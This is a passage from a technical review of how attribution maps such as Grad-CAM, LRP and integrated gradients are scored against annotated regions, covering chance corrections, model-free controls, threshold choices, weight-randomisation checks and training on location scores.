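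Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the box-based test. That seems right, but they changed two things at once by replacing the box with a mask and scoring the whole map instead of only its peak. Also running the pointing game on the masks would show how much each change contributed.

The smaller differences between methods also deserve some caution. The paper reports a sample of 1,000 images, but on five of the eight models, 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02. This pattern would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images, but a sample of 50 would produce it. If the sample was that small, many of the scores have a standard error of 4 to 7 percentage points. Grad-CAM's hit rate of 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, for example, would then be indistinguishable from chance instead of slightly below it. Its mass accuracy of 0.27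 on that model, or 0.11 after correction, supports the view that it works poorly there.

### Controls that ignore the model

A uniform map is a weak baseline because objects tend to be near the middle of the picture. A better control is a fixed blob in the centre of every image, which uses neither the image's content nor the model. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) included this control when comparing attribution methods for a video classifier on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects. READ is also the name of the method the paper proposes, MambaLRP is a version of LRP for this type of network, and Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM. The table includes corrected hit rates that use first the random map and then the centre blob as the chance level.

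| Map | Pointing game | Corrected for random | Corrected for centre | IoU | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0 | −0.87 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Centre blob | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.32 | Not reported |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

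Layer-CAM and integrated gradients compare well with the random map, but neither beats the centre blob on the pointing game or IoU. These scores therefore provide no evidence that the maps contain more than a guess about where objects usually are. The maps could still be right, since a model that uses an object in the middle should have a map that peaks there. READ has the highest mass accuracy, at 0.86, but this is hard to judge without a figure for the centre blob.

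The IoU scores are close together partly because their possible range is narrow. The evaluators highlighted the top 25% of each map, and the random map's mass accuracy suggests the boxes cover about 49% of the frame. The formula above gives a chance level of 0.20, close to the measured 0.19. The best possible IoU is about 0.25/0.49, or 0.51, because the highlighted part is too small to fill the boxes. A correction that treats 1 as the maximum would therefore understate every method's score. With 0.51 as the maximum, MambaLRP's corrected IoU is 0.50 instead of 0.20.

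The same study tested whether the maps picked out a step of the procedure that annotators had marked in instructional videos. The marked step takes up about half of the sampled frames, so chance is about 50%. READ's most important frame fell within the step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on the size of the network. This was the best result of any method, but after correction for chance it is only 0.07 to 0.19. On the mid-sized network, Layer-CAM scored 18%, far below chance. Its maps peaked at the first frame in 72% of clips, which Trędowicz and colleagues link to the order in which the network reads the frames. A score this far below chance is a sign of systematic bias and is more informative than one near chance.

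Other controls use the image but not what the model has learned. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added artificial lesions to real brain scans and trained networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. They scored the maps by rank accuracy and compared them with the Sobel and Laplace edge filters. They also included attribution maps from a network with random weights, whose 50% classification accuracy was no better than guessing.

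An edge filter produces the same map whatever the model does. If it scores as well as an attribution method, the method may be scoring well only because lesions have visible borders. The untrained network is a different test, because its maps can also pick up patterns that come from the network's design or from the attribution method. Both controls are useful when a method is suspected of tracing edges, as guided backpropagation is. Oliveira and colleagues plot the controls' scores without giving the numbers, so the paper is more useful for its design than for the exact gap between the methods' scores and the controls'.

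Edge filters are an especially demanding control for this task. The lesions differ in shape, so a good network probably uses their borders as evidence, and a faithful map might look much like an edge map around each lesion. The main difference would be at the skull and brain folds, which also have sharp edges but carry no information about the class.

### Normalised distances

Distances have a chance level too, but the usual ways of normalising them don't correct for it. A random point in a square image is on average only 0.27 diagonals from the centre, so a map no better than chance can have a distance that looks small once divided by the diagonal. Koparir and colleagues reported 0.17 for folds in brain slides, which could be more than half the distance expected for a randomly placed spot.

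Dividing the distance of a miss by the width of the region shows how large the miss is compared with the target. A miss of 18 pixels is serious for a lesion 10 pixels wide and minor for one 90 pixels wide. But large regions are already easier to get close to, and dividing by their width improves their scores further. This method also doesn't work for a region that is a single point, such as an active region on the Sun.

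A third option is to divide by the distance expected from random placement. The evaluator moves the highlighted areas to random positions without changing their shape or size, measures the distance each time, and takes the average, E. For an observed distance d:

normalised distance score = 1 − d/E

This is the chance correction from above, with a distance of 0 as the perfect result. A score of 0 means the map is no closer to the region than a randomly placed copy of itself would be.

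For the solar flare scores, it is simpler to leave the map in place and move the active regions. Suppose the solar disk has a radius R of 200 pixels and the map highlights a single circle of radius r in the middle. Averaging the distance to the circle over all points on the disk gives:

E = 2R/3 − r + r³ / (3R²)

| Radius of the highlighted circle | Share of the disk | PS expected by chance | ACR expected by chance |
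|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 93.9 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 25% | 41.7 | 0.25 |
| 190 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A map that covers 90% of the disk would typically get a PS of about half a pixel, far better than the mean of 29.4 for model M2, but its normalised score would be about 0. A map that covers the whole disk gets perfect scores from the original formulas, but its normalised score is undefined because d and E are both 0, and the ACR correction also gives 0/0.

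The table also shows why M2's PS of 29.4 pixels is hard to interpret. A circle that covers about 35% of the disk would get the same PS by chance, but 29.4 pixels would be a good result for a map with one small highlight. M2's ACR of 0.55 is similarly ambiguous, because correcting for chance would reduce it to 0.36 if the highlighted areas cover 30% of the disk and to 0 if they cover 55%.

Active regions mostly appear in two bands, one on each side of the solar equator. A map that always highlighted those bands would beat random placement without using the day's image, much like the centre blob in the video study. A stricter control would compare each map with the active regions from other, randomly chosen dates, which tend to lie in the same bands.

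## How thresholds change the score

IoU, the Hausdorff distance and the solar flare scores are all calculated from a highlighted area, but an attribution map is a grid of graded values. The evaluator therefore has to binarise the map by choosing a threshold that separates highlighted pixels from the rest. This choice can reverse the ranking of two maps, two attribution methods or two models.

### Five ways to cut a map

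A fixed threshold highlights every pixel above a set value, such as 0.5, usually after scaling the map to run from 0 to 1. The highlighted area can range from a single pixel to most of the image.

A top-share cut highlights a fixed share of the pixels, such as the 10% with the highest values. It depends only on the order of the values, so scaling doesn't affect it. However, it highlights the same share of every map, even one with no clear peak, and this fixed size limits IoU. If the region fills 2% of the image, a top-10% highlight can't have an IoU above 0.2.

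A region-sized cut, which rank accuracy uses, removes that limit by highlighting exactly as many pixels as the region contains. Because the annotation sets the size of the highlight, this cut can't show whether a map is too broad or too narrow.

Otsu's method derives the cut from the map's own histogram. It tries every possible cut, computes the variance of the values on each side, and keeps the cut with the smallest weighted sum of the two variances (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024, *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*). Scaling the map doesn't change which pixels the method highlights. Zheng and colleagues applied it to the absolute values of their solar Grad-CAM maps. They argued that a fixed cut of 0.5 on a scaled map doesn't necessarily pick out the most relevant areas.

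The evaluator can also tune a cut on held-out images that have annotations, then apply it unchanged to the test images.

Maps A and B from the section on overlap scores show how much the results of these rules can differ. Map A has a value of 1 at five of the ten region pixels, while map B has 0.6 at all ten and 0.2 at 30 background pixels. The table shows the IoU for each rule, with a range where the score depends on how the software breaks ties.

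| Rule | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.3, after min-max scaling | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Top 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Region-sized (top 10%) | 0.33 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20% | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Otsu's method | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Map B scores better than map A at a threshold of 0.5 and worse at 0.1, where its background haze counts as highlighted. At a threshold of 0.3, the result depends on scaling. Min-max scaling stretches map B's highest value from 0.6 to 1, which raises the haze from 0.2 to 0.33, just above the threshold. Map A already runs from 0 to 1, so scaling leaves it unchanged.

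Otsu's method separates map B's region from its haze perfectly, but only by a small margin. If the haze had a value of 0.25 instead of 0.2, grouping it with the region would give the smallest variance. The IoU would then drop from 1.00 to 0.25, even though every region pixel would still rank above every background pixel.

### The drowning networks under two cuts

The same thing happens with real maps. Zeng and colleagues used three networks to tell drowning from other causes of death. They scored the networks' maps twice, once in their original form, where apparently any activated pixel counted as highlighted, and once after thresholding them with Otsu's method. The table gives the median scores and each network's classification performance, measured as the area under the ROC curve.

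| Network | Classification | IoU, original | IoU, Otsu | Share of highlight in annotated area, original | Same share, Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

AlexNet has the highest IoU on the original maps, but VGG16 overtakes it after Otsu's method. This affects one of the study's main findings, that networks with higher classification performance agreed less with the annotators. On the original maps, IoU falls as classification improves, but this pattern disappears after Otsu's method. The share of the highlight that lies in the annotated area still follows the pattern, so the finding is reasonably secure for that share but not for IoU.

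Zeng and colleagues also warn that the size of the highlight limits IoU. The original highlights covered about three to four times the annotated area, so they put the highest possible IoU at around 0.35. But AlexNet scored 0.48, so this limit can't apply to every network. Judging by the median scores, AlexNet's highlights were about as large as the annotated area and Inception-ResNet-V2's were about seven times as large. That would limit Inception-ResNet-V2 to an IoU of about 0.14, which matches its score. Its maps covered everything the annotators had marked, and its score was low only because they were so broad.

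### Graded and binarised scores on four datasets

Karagoz and colleagues ran a much broader test of Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and plain gradients on 2D shapes, 3D shapes, brain scans and chest scans. They drew each known region in four ways, as a filled mask, a boundary, a box and a point.

The study used five families of scores: IoU, the pointing game, mass accuracy, the share of mass outside the region, and the Hausdorff distance. Each had a graded form, computed from the map's values, and a binarised form, which used the top 10% of pixels in the main comparison. The share of mass outside the region is 1 minus mass accuracy, so the rankings exclude it.

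Karagoz and colleagues standardised the scores and averaged them over the remaining four families. For each attribution method, they then ranked the four region forms from best to worst match, once with graded scores and once with binarised scores. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four region forms make six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that five pairs kept their order and one reversed.

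The published scores also allow a comparison that the paper doesn't make. For each region form, the four attribution methods' standardised scores add up to zero, so they show which method did best on that form. The last column of the table shows how often the best method changed.

| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Methods whose best region form changed | Region forms whose best method changed |
|---|---|---|---|
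| 2D shapes | 0.67 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 |
| 3D shapes | 0.42 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 |
| Chest scans | −0.17 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 |

Karagoz and colleagues conclude that results for the chest scans depend most on whether the score is graded or binarised. For Guided Grad-CAM on these scans, the order of the region forms (box, mask, boundary, point) reversed completely when the type of score changed. However, only 50 chest scans had annotations, and resampling them gave wide error ranges even for the graded scores. The paper has no such ranges for the binarised scores.

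The last column probably matters more in practice, because most evaluators have one kind of annotation and want to choose between methods. On the brain scans, switching from graded to binarised scores changed the best method from Guided Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM on all four region forms. On the 3D shapes, integrated gradients went from first to last on boxes and boundaries. These reversals are much larger than the one change of best region form on the brain scans, where Grad-CAM's mask overtook its box by only 0.006 standard deviations.

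Binarisation doesn't explain all of these changes, because the binarised and graded distances also use different formulas. The binarised Hausdorff distance takes the worst mismatch in either direction, while its graded counterpart, the attribution-weighted distance, averages over the whole map.

Combining a top-10% cut with a point annotation causes a separate problem. In the 2D images, the point is a disk of 13 pixels and the highlight has about 5,000, so IoU can't exceed 0.003 for a single object. Standardising these scores makes tiny differences between them as large as any others in the average.

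Karagoz and colleagues also recomputed the binarised scores at ten thresholds, from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. They measured each score's sensitivity to the threshold by the interquartile range of its values, the spread of the middle half. The pointing game was the least sensitive, IoU and mass accuracy were moderately sensitive, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive.

The pointing game's score should be the same at every threshold, because the highest pixel always stays highlighted. On the brain scans, though, the score often settled only when the top 15% to 30% of pixels were highlighted. This suggests that the software differed slightly from the published formula, perhaps in how it handled ties.

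The Hausdorff distance's place at the other end of the ranking is less certain. It is measured in pixels and can vary by dozens, while IoU and mass accuracy can't vary by more than 1, and the paper doesn't describe putting them on a common scale before comparing their ranges. Scale may also explain why point annotations appeared so stable under IoU, since a score that is always close to zero can't change much. The Hausdorff distance is probably still sensitive, because one newly highlighted speck can determine it, but the ranking is weak evidence of how sensitive it is.

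The appendix includes another measure that doesn't depend on units. It finds the threshold from which a curve stays close to its final value, within 5% of the curve's total range. Here the pointing game is still the most stable, but the Hausdorff distance is no longer clearly worse than IoU. With Grad-CAM on the 2D shapes, for example, the Hausdorff distance settled at the top 50% for masks, and IoU only at the top 90%.

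A curve that settles early isn't necessarily good, however. Its final value is the score for highlighting every pixel, so settling at the top 20% may only mean that highlighting a fifth of the pixels scores about the same as highlighting all of them. Checking whether the methods stay in the same order from, say, the top 5% to the top 20% would be more useful.

### The settings of the solar flare pipeline

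The solar flare pipeline determines the highlighted area with several settings rather than a single cut. PS and ACR don't penalise extra highlighting, so enlarging the area either lowers PS and raises ACR or leaves them unchanged. The table shows the effect of raising each setting.

| Setting | Published value | Effect of a higher value | PS | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower edge threshold | 30 | Drops weak edges connected to strong ones | Rises | Falls |
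| Upper edge threshold | 50 | Drops patches with no steep edge | Rises | Falls |
| Linking distance | 10 pixels | Joins clusters and fills the gaps between them | Falls | Rises |
| Minimum points per cluster | 2 | Discards more small clusters | Rises | Falls |
| East buffer | 5 pixels | Widens every area | Falls | Rises |
| West buffer | 40 pixels | Widens every area | Falls | Rises |

The final step merges only small areas, so an area that grows past the size limit might no longer merge with its neighbours. These directions may therefore have exceptions.

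The edge thresholds apply to steepness, not importance. With the filter used in common software, a smooth patch that rises from 0 to 255 over 100 pixels gives a reading of about 20, below both thresholds. A single pixel with a value of 30 on a black background gives a reading of about 60 and counts as an edge. The pipeline could therefore miss the strongest part of a smooth map and keep a faint speck. Guided Grad-CAM maps are grainy, so this may be rare in the published results, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the same thresholds on ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

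A small change in the linking distance can change the score greatly. In the earlier example, 130 specks about 9.7 pixels apart around the rim of the solar disk were enough for a perfect score. If each speck is a single edge pixel, lowering the linking distance from 10 pixels to 9 isolates them all, so the algorithm discards them as noise and the map has no highlighted area. Real maps are unlikely to be this extreme, but clusters with gaps close to 10 pixels could merge or separate with a similarly small change.

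If the final merging step is ignored, removing the buffers would increase each distance by at most 40 pixels. Model M1's mean PS would then be between 61.4 and 101.4, and M2's between 29.4 and 69.4. These ranges overlap slightly, so the buffers could account for M2's lead, but only if they shortened M2's distances in nearly every case and M1's hardly at all. The lead is probably real, although its size is uncertain. The two ACRs differ by only 0.003, so almost any change of settings could reverse their order.

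The buffers also favour models whose maps have many small highlights over models whose maps have a single large one. They expand a highlight of 10 by 10 pixels to 55 by 10, which is 5.5 times its area, but they increase the area of a 100 by 100 highlight by less than half.

The pipeline's developers published results for only one combination of settings. The later solar studies by Le and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues don't seem to report results for others. A useful test would double and halve each setting in turn and report both scores for both models, along with the share of the disk that the highlighted areas cover.

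### Remedies and their costs

The most informative remedy is to plot the score at every threshold. For maps A and B, the plot would show that map B is better between 0.2 and 0.6 and worse everywhere else. When curves cross, neither map is better at every threshold, and a curve averaged over images can hide that different images need different thresholds. Plotting the score against the share of highlighted pixels, instead of against pixel values, keeps the curve from depending on how the evaluator scaled the maps.

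Averaging over many thresholds reduces the curve to one number. Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) did this in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, which studies how privacy protections during training affect attribution maps. They blurred each map and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. To avoid depending on any particular threshold, they then applied ten equally spaced ones and averaged the share of the highlight that lay in the known region.

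The average IoU still depends on scaling and on the range of thresholds. With thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, map A averages 0.50. Map B averages 0.45 before min-max scaling and 0.78 after, so scaling reverses the order of the maps. A map that scores 0.5 at every threshold also gets the same average as one that scores 1 at half the thresholds and 0 at the rest.

A third option is to report each method's score at its best threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for networks that learn only from image labels but have to draw a box around the object. The standard method was class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Later methods spread the map over more of the object, and their papers reported large improvements. Many evaluators used a fixed threshold, usually 0.2, which can favour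 a broader map even when it ranks the pixels no better.

Choe and colleagues gave every method its best threshold and the same amount of annotated data for tuning. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5, and for images with masks they used average precision. CAM averaged 63.8% over three datasets and three networks, and the best of five later methods averaged only 0.2 points more. Choe and colleagues attribute the improvements reported in earlier work partly to fixed thresholds and partly to differences in tuning and training.

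That result holds for the methods of the time. In 2024, Murtaza and colleagues also scored each method at its best threshold and found that a method from 2023 located 92% of birds correctly, against 70% for CAM. Thresholds can't explain this improvement, but the newer method also used a different type of network, which may account for part of it.

Best-cut scores are optimistic because they use the test annotations to choose the cut. Choosing the best cut also raises the scores of maps that contain no information about the model. Choe and colleagues tested a fixed blob in the centre of every image and noted that its width made no difference, since the best cut always gives it the highest-scoring size. The blob scored 52.5% on everyday photographs, where CAM averaged 63.5%. With the blob as the chance level, CAM's corrected score is only 0.23.

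Tuning the threshold on held-out images avoids using the test annotations, and it may lower the score only slightly. Murtaza and colleagues found that CAM's score on the bird photographs fell from 70.4% to 69.2% when they chose the threshold using held-out boxes instead of the test boxes. But the held-out annotations have to be accurate. When they used boxes from an automatic tool that matched the true boxes poorly, the score fell to 22.8%. Murtaza and colleagues also report that Otsu's method, which needs no annotations, gave low scores that understated how well the maps could perform.

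The minimum IoU of 0.5 for a correct box is a threshold too, and it can also change how methods rank. On everyday photographs, CAM had slightly more correct boxes than a method called Hide-and-Seek (64.1% against 63.8%), but its average IoU was lower (57.9% against 58.5%). Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting the average IoU. Choe and colleagues later switched to averaging the share of correct boxes at IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

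Threshold-free scores avoid the cut, but most of them depend on something else. Mass accuracy and the graded IoU that Karagoz and colleagues used both depend on scaling. Graded IoU compares the map's value with the region's value (1 inside, 0 outside) at each pixel, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. It gives map A 0.50 and map B 0.38, but both get 0.50 after min-max scaling. The same group's graded pointing game raises every value to a power before computing the share in the region. Squaring map B raised this share from 0.50 to 0.75 in the previous section, and a power of 3 raises it to 0.90, so the power works much like a threshold.

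Average precision computed separately for each image depends only on how the pixels rank by attribution value. The version that Choe and colleagues proposed pools the pixels of all images at each threshold, so the scaling of each map also affects the score. Min-max scaling gives a map with almost no evidence the same maximum value as a map with strong evidence, and the pooled curve then combines pixels from both.

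## What a high score shows about the model

Researchers often present a good location score as evidence that a model makes its decisions for the right reasons. The inference has three premises:

1. The score beats what a map made without the model would get.
2. The map shows what the model's output depends on.
3. The region of interest contains the proper evidence for the label and no shortcut.

From these it is supposed to follow that the model decides on the proper evidence.

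A location score can support only the first premise, and only when the evaluator reports a suitable control with it. The other two need a different kind of evidence. Published scores are also usually averages, which can hide bad cases even if all three premises hold. In the X-ray example with the tumour and the cross, a mean mass accuracy of 0.8 could come from a model that relies entirely on the tumour in four images out of five and entirely on the cross in the fifth.

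### Beating a map made without the model

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight attribution methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia. As a control, they averaged all the outlined or boxed regions in each collection's training and validation images and used the resulting map for every patient. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for the control, for the best and worst attribution methods, and for networks trained specifically to find the abnormality.

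| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average mask or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI, which divides the image into segments and scores each as a whole, beat the control on either collection. A high score from any of the other seven therefore does not support a conclusion about the model. Lungs appear in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so guessing the same region every time scores well.

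The premise is easy to check, and some maps satisfy it. XRAI, for example, beat the average mask by a statistically significant margin on both collections. But the same study found that XRAI's maps stayed similar after random numbers replaced all of the network's weights, which raises doubts about the second premise.

### Maps that look the same for any model

Suppose a lesion fills 5% of a scan but contains 80% of the scan's sharp edges. A simple edge filter would have a mass accuracy of 0.8, far above the chance level of 0.05. An attribution method that mostly traces edges would score about as well whether the network is sound, relies on a mark in the corner, or has learned nothing. A method that tends to highlight whole objects has the same problem on photographs, because the annotated region is usually the most prominent object.

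Weight-randomisation tests can detect this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. At each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even with every layer randomised. Integrated gradients maps still looked like the original picture, and their ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but their correlation with the original maps dropped to zero when the comparison included signs.

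In a second test in the same paper, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels, yet its guided backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the input, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit.

The version of the test most relevant to interpreting a location score recomputes the score itself. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on the pneumonia images, did this with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Randomising the weights lowered Grad-CAM's score considerably, but did not much lower the scores for plain gradients, smoothed integrated gradients and XRAI. The pattern was similar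 when the researchers randomly flipped the labels and retrained the network. In the longer study, which used the precision-recall area, smoothed integrated gradients and SmoothGrad located pneumonia better on the random network than on the trained one. XRAI did better on the trained network, so its maps carry some information from training even though they fail the similarity test.

*FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026), a study of a network trained to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, shows why an evaluator should run both kinds of test. SmoothGrad's highest pixel fell on diseased tissue in 61.6% of images and Grad-CAM's in 32.0%, against a chance level of 15.6%, though the two methods had almost the same mass accuracy (0.20 and 0.22). The study counted leaf pixels as diseased if their colour fell outside the range of healthy leaves, so any method that responds to contrast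 would tend to find them. Replacing the final layer's weights with random numbers left SmoothGrad's maps with a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's lead on the highest-pixel measure may therefore come partly from contrast in the photographs.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Some researchers think randomisation tests are unfair to good methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on these tests but clearly beat gradient methods on a faithfulness test. The faithfulness test covers parts of the image and checks whether the class score changes as the map predicts.

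One is that noise passes the test. Many evaluators compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about 0, so the term is close to 0. In the test, this counts as a strong dependence on the weights, even though the maps contain no information. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

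The other explanation is that randomisation from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it either. A faithful map should then leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. By this argument, SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.75 in the crop study is less damaging than it looks, because only the final layer had been randomised. After full randomisation, the correlation was 0.26, not far from Grad-CAM's 0.18.

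The dispute is unsettled, but it has changed how researchers run the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated version that combines several objects in one image to control where the relevant features are. Guided backpropagation passes this version. *Playing the Network Backward* still uses the original procedure but deliberately leaves out the similarity measure SSIM. The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers hardly changed SplitLRP's maps by two measures, which stayed at about 0.99 and 1.00 (1 means no change), while SSIM fell to about 0.5.

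Recomputing the location score on a fully randomised network avoids most of these difficulties. Noise can pass a similarity test, but it can't get a high location score, and full randomisation leaves no trained layers to keep the maps similar. If the score stays high, it isn't evidence of what the model has learned. If the score falls to the level of the control, the map depends on training in some way, but it could still poorly reflect what drives the output.

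### The brain tumour study

A map's location score can be a poor guide to its faithfulness, even for Grad-CAM, which usually passes randomisation tests. In October 2026, Akter and colleagues compared two versions of a ResNet-50 network that classifies three types of brain tumour. One had ordinary training, and the other also had consistency training, which makes Grad-CAM maps of an image before and after flipping or cropping it. Consistency training rewards the network when the second map matches the first after the same flip or crop, and penalises it when the second map resembles maps of other images. Training did not use the tumour masks.

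The researchers measured faithfulness with three tests that change the image and track the class probability. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map should make the probability fall quickly. Insertion starts from a baseline image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The third test, IROF, divides the image into 70 patches and removes the most important ones first.

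| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Pointing game, pituitary tumours | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| Mass accuracy, pituitary tumours | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

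Consistency training raised both location scores by more than twice their standard deviation across the five groups of patients. Among the faithfulness tests, insertion scores were better with consistency training, deletion scores were better with ordinary training, and IROF scores showed no difference. Akter and colleagues conclude that better location scores aren't evidence of better faithfulness. The differences in insertion and deletion were smaller than their standard deviations, so the study found no sign of a general improvement in faithfulness but can't rule one out.

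With ordinary training, pituitary tumours had the worst location scores of the three tumour types but the best results on deletion (0.07) and IROF (0.91). The network might be using something outside the tumour, which the map correctly highlights. This is plausible because earlier work had shown that other parts of these scans reveal the tumour type. Or the network might predict "pituitary" only when nearly the whole image is intact, so removing almost any pixels would lower the probability. The low insertion score of 0.43 fits the second explanation better. Removing the same number of pixels at random would help to decide between them.

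The researchers acknowledge that their study is small in scope. It covers one dataset, one network design, one attribution method and one random seed. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut out the tumour. The researchers also didn't measure consistency itself, which the training was meant to improve.

### Training directly on a location score

Consistency training raised the location scores only indirectly. Other methods use the annotations in training, which changes what the score can show. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained networks to minimise

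total loss = classification loss + λ × location loss

where λ sets how much location matters. In one version, the location loss was simply minus the mass accuracy. In another, it was the average difference between the map and the annotated box, which rewards a map for filling the box evenly. The first version gave the best mass accuracy and the second gave the best IoU. Each kind of training thus mainly improved the score that resembled its own target. It also took very little annotation. With boxes for 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, mass accuracy rose by up to 23 percentage points.

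Training can raise a location score by making the network rely more on the region, or by changing the map while the network keeps using the same evidence. The second is plausible, since Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations that adversarial manipulation can produce almost any attribution map with negligible change to the prediction. Once the score is a training target, a high value mostly shows that the training worked. On new images, it also shows that the network has learned to locate the objects, because otherwise the maps couldn't highlight them. However, a network can locate an object and still classify it by its surroundings.

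Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether models with better-placed maps also rely more on the right features. They built a chest X-ray dataset in which the camera view was a shortcut. In the training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test images the pattern was reversed. A network that relied on the view would therefore do worse than guessing. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for classification, where guessing gives 0.5, and the IoU between the gradient map and the annotated boxes.

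| Training | Classification | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the box | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on changes when pixels outside the box are shuffled | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The network with the best maps did no better than guessing, and the network least affected by the shortcut had slightly worse maps than the ordinary one. On synthetic images, however, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, IoU and accuracy rose together. The paper cautions that its samples were small and the shifts between its training and test images were large, so the weak relationship may not hold everywhere.

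Rao and colleagues make the best case for such training. They used bird photographs in which every training image showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. With boxes for 1% of the images, training on mass accuracy raised accuracy on the hardest test group, waterbirds on land, from 43.4% to 56.1%. This is good evidence that the network relied less on the background, but it comes from test images on which the shortcut fails and would be just as convincing without a location score. The networks also used a special design called B-cos, whose maps follow directly from the network's own calculation, so the second premise was better supported than it is for most post hoc methods.

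Another approach trains the model on a target taken from its own behaviour instead of from an annotation. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that two Grad-CAM maps can agree even when the network used different evidence. Their method searches for a small set of image regions that is enough to produce the prediction, then trains the network to use the corresponding regions when the image is flipped or rotated. On one network, insertion scores improved by 52% and deletion scores by 62%. Some of this improvement follows from the method itself, because the search already selects regions that raise the class score when present and lower it when absent. Accuracy on transformed images is a more independent measure, and it rose by only 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points on two other networks.

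### The right place and the right feature

Even if the map is faithful and the highlights are in the region, the model may be using the wrong feature there. In the pneumonia images, the camera view affects the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and abdomen, so part of the shortcut lies inside the annotated boxes. Viviano and colleagues point out that none of their training methods can remove a misleading feature of this kind. A location score can't detect it either, because a map that highlights the lung looks the same whether the network responds to an infection or to the camera view's effect on the lung's appearance.

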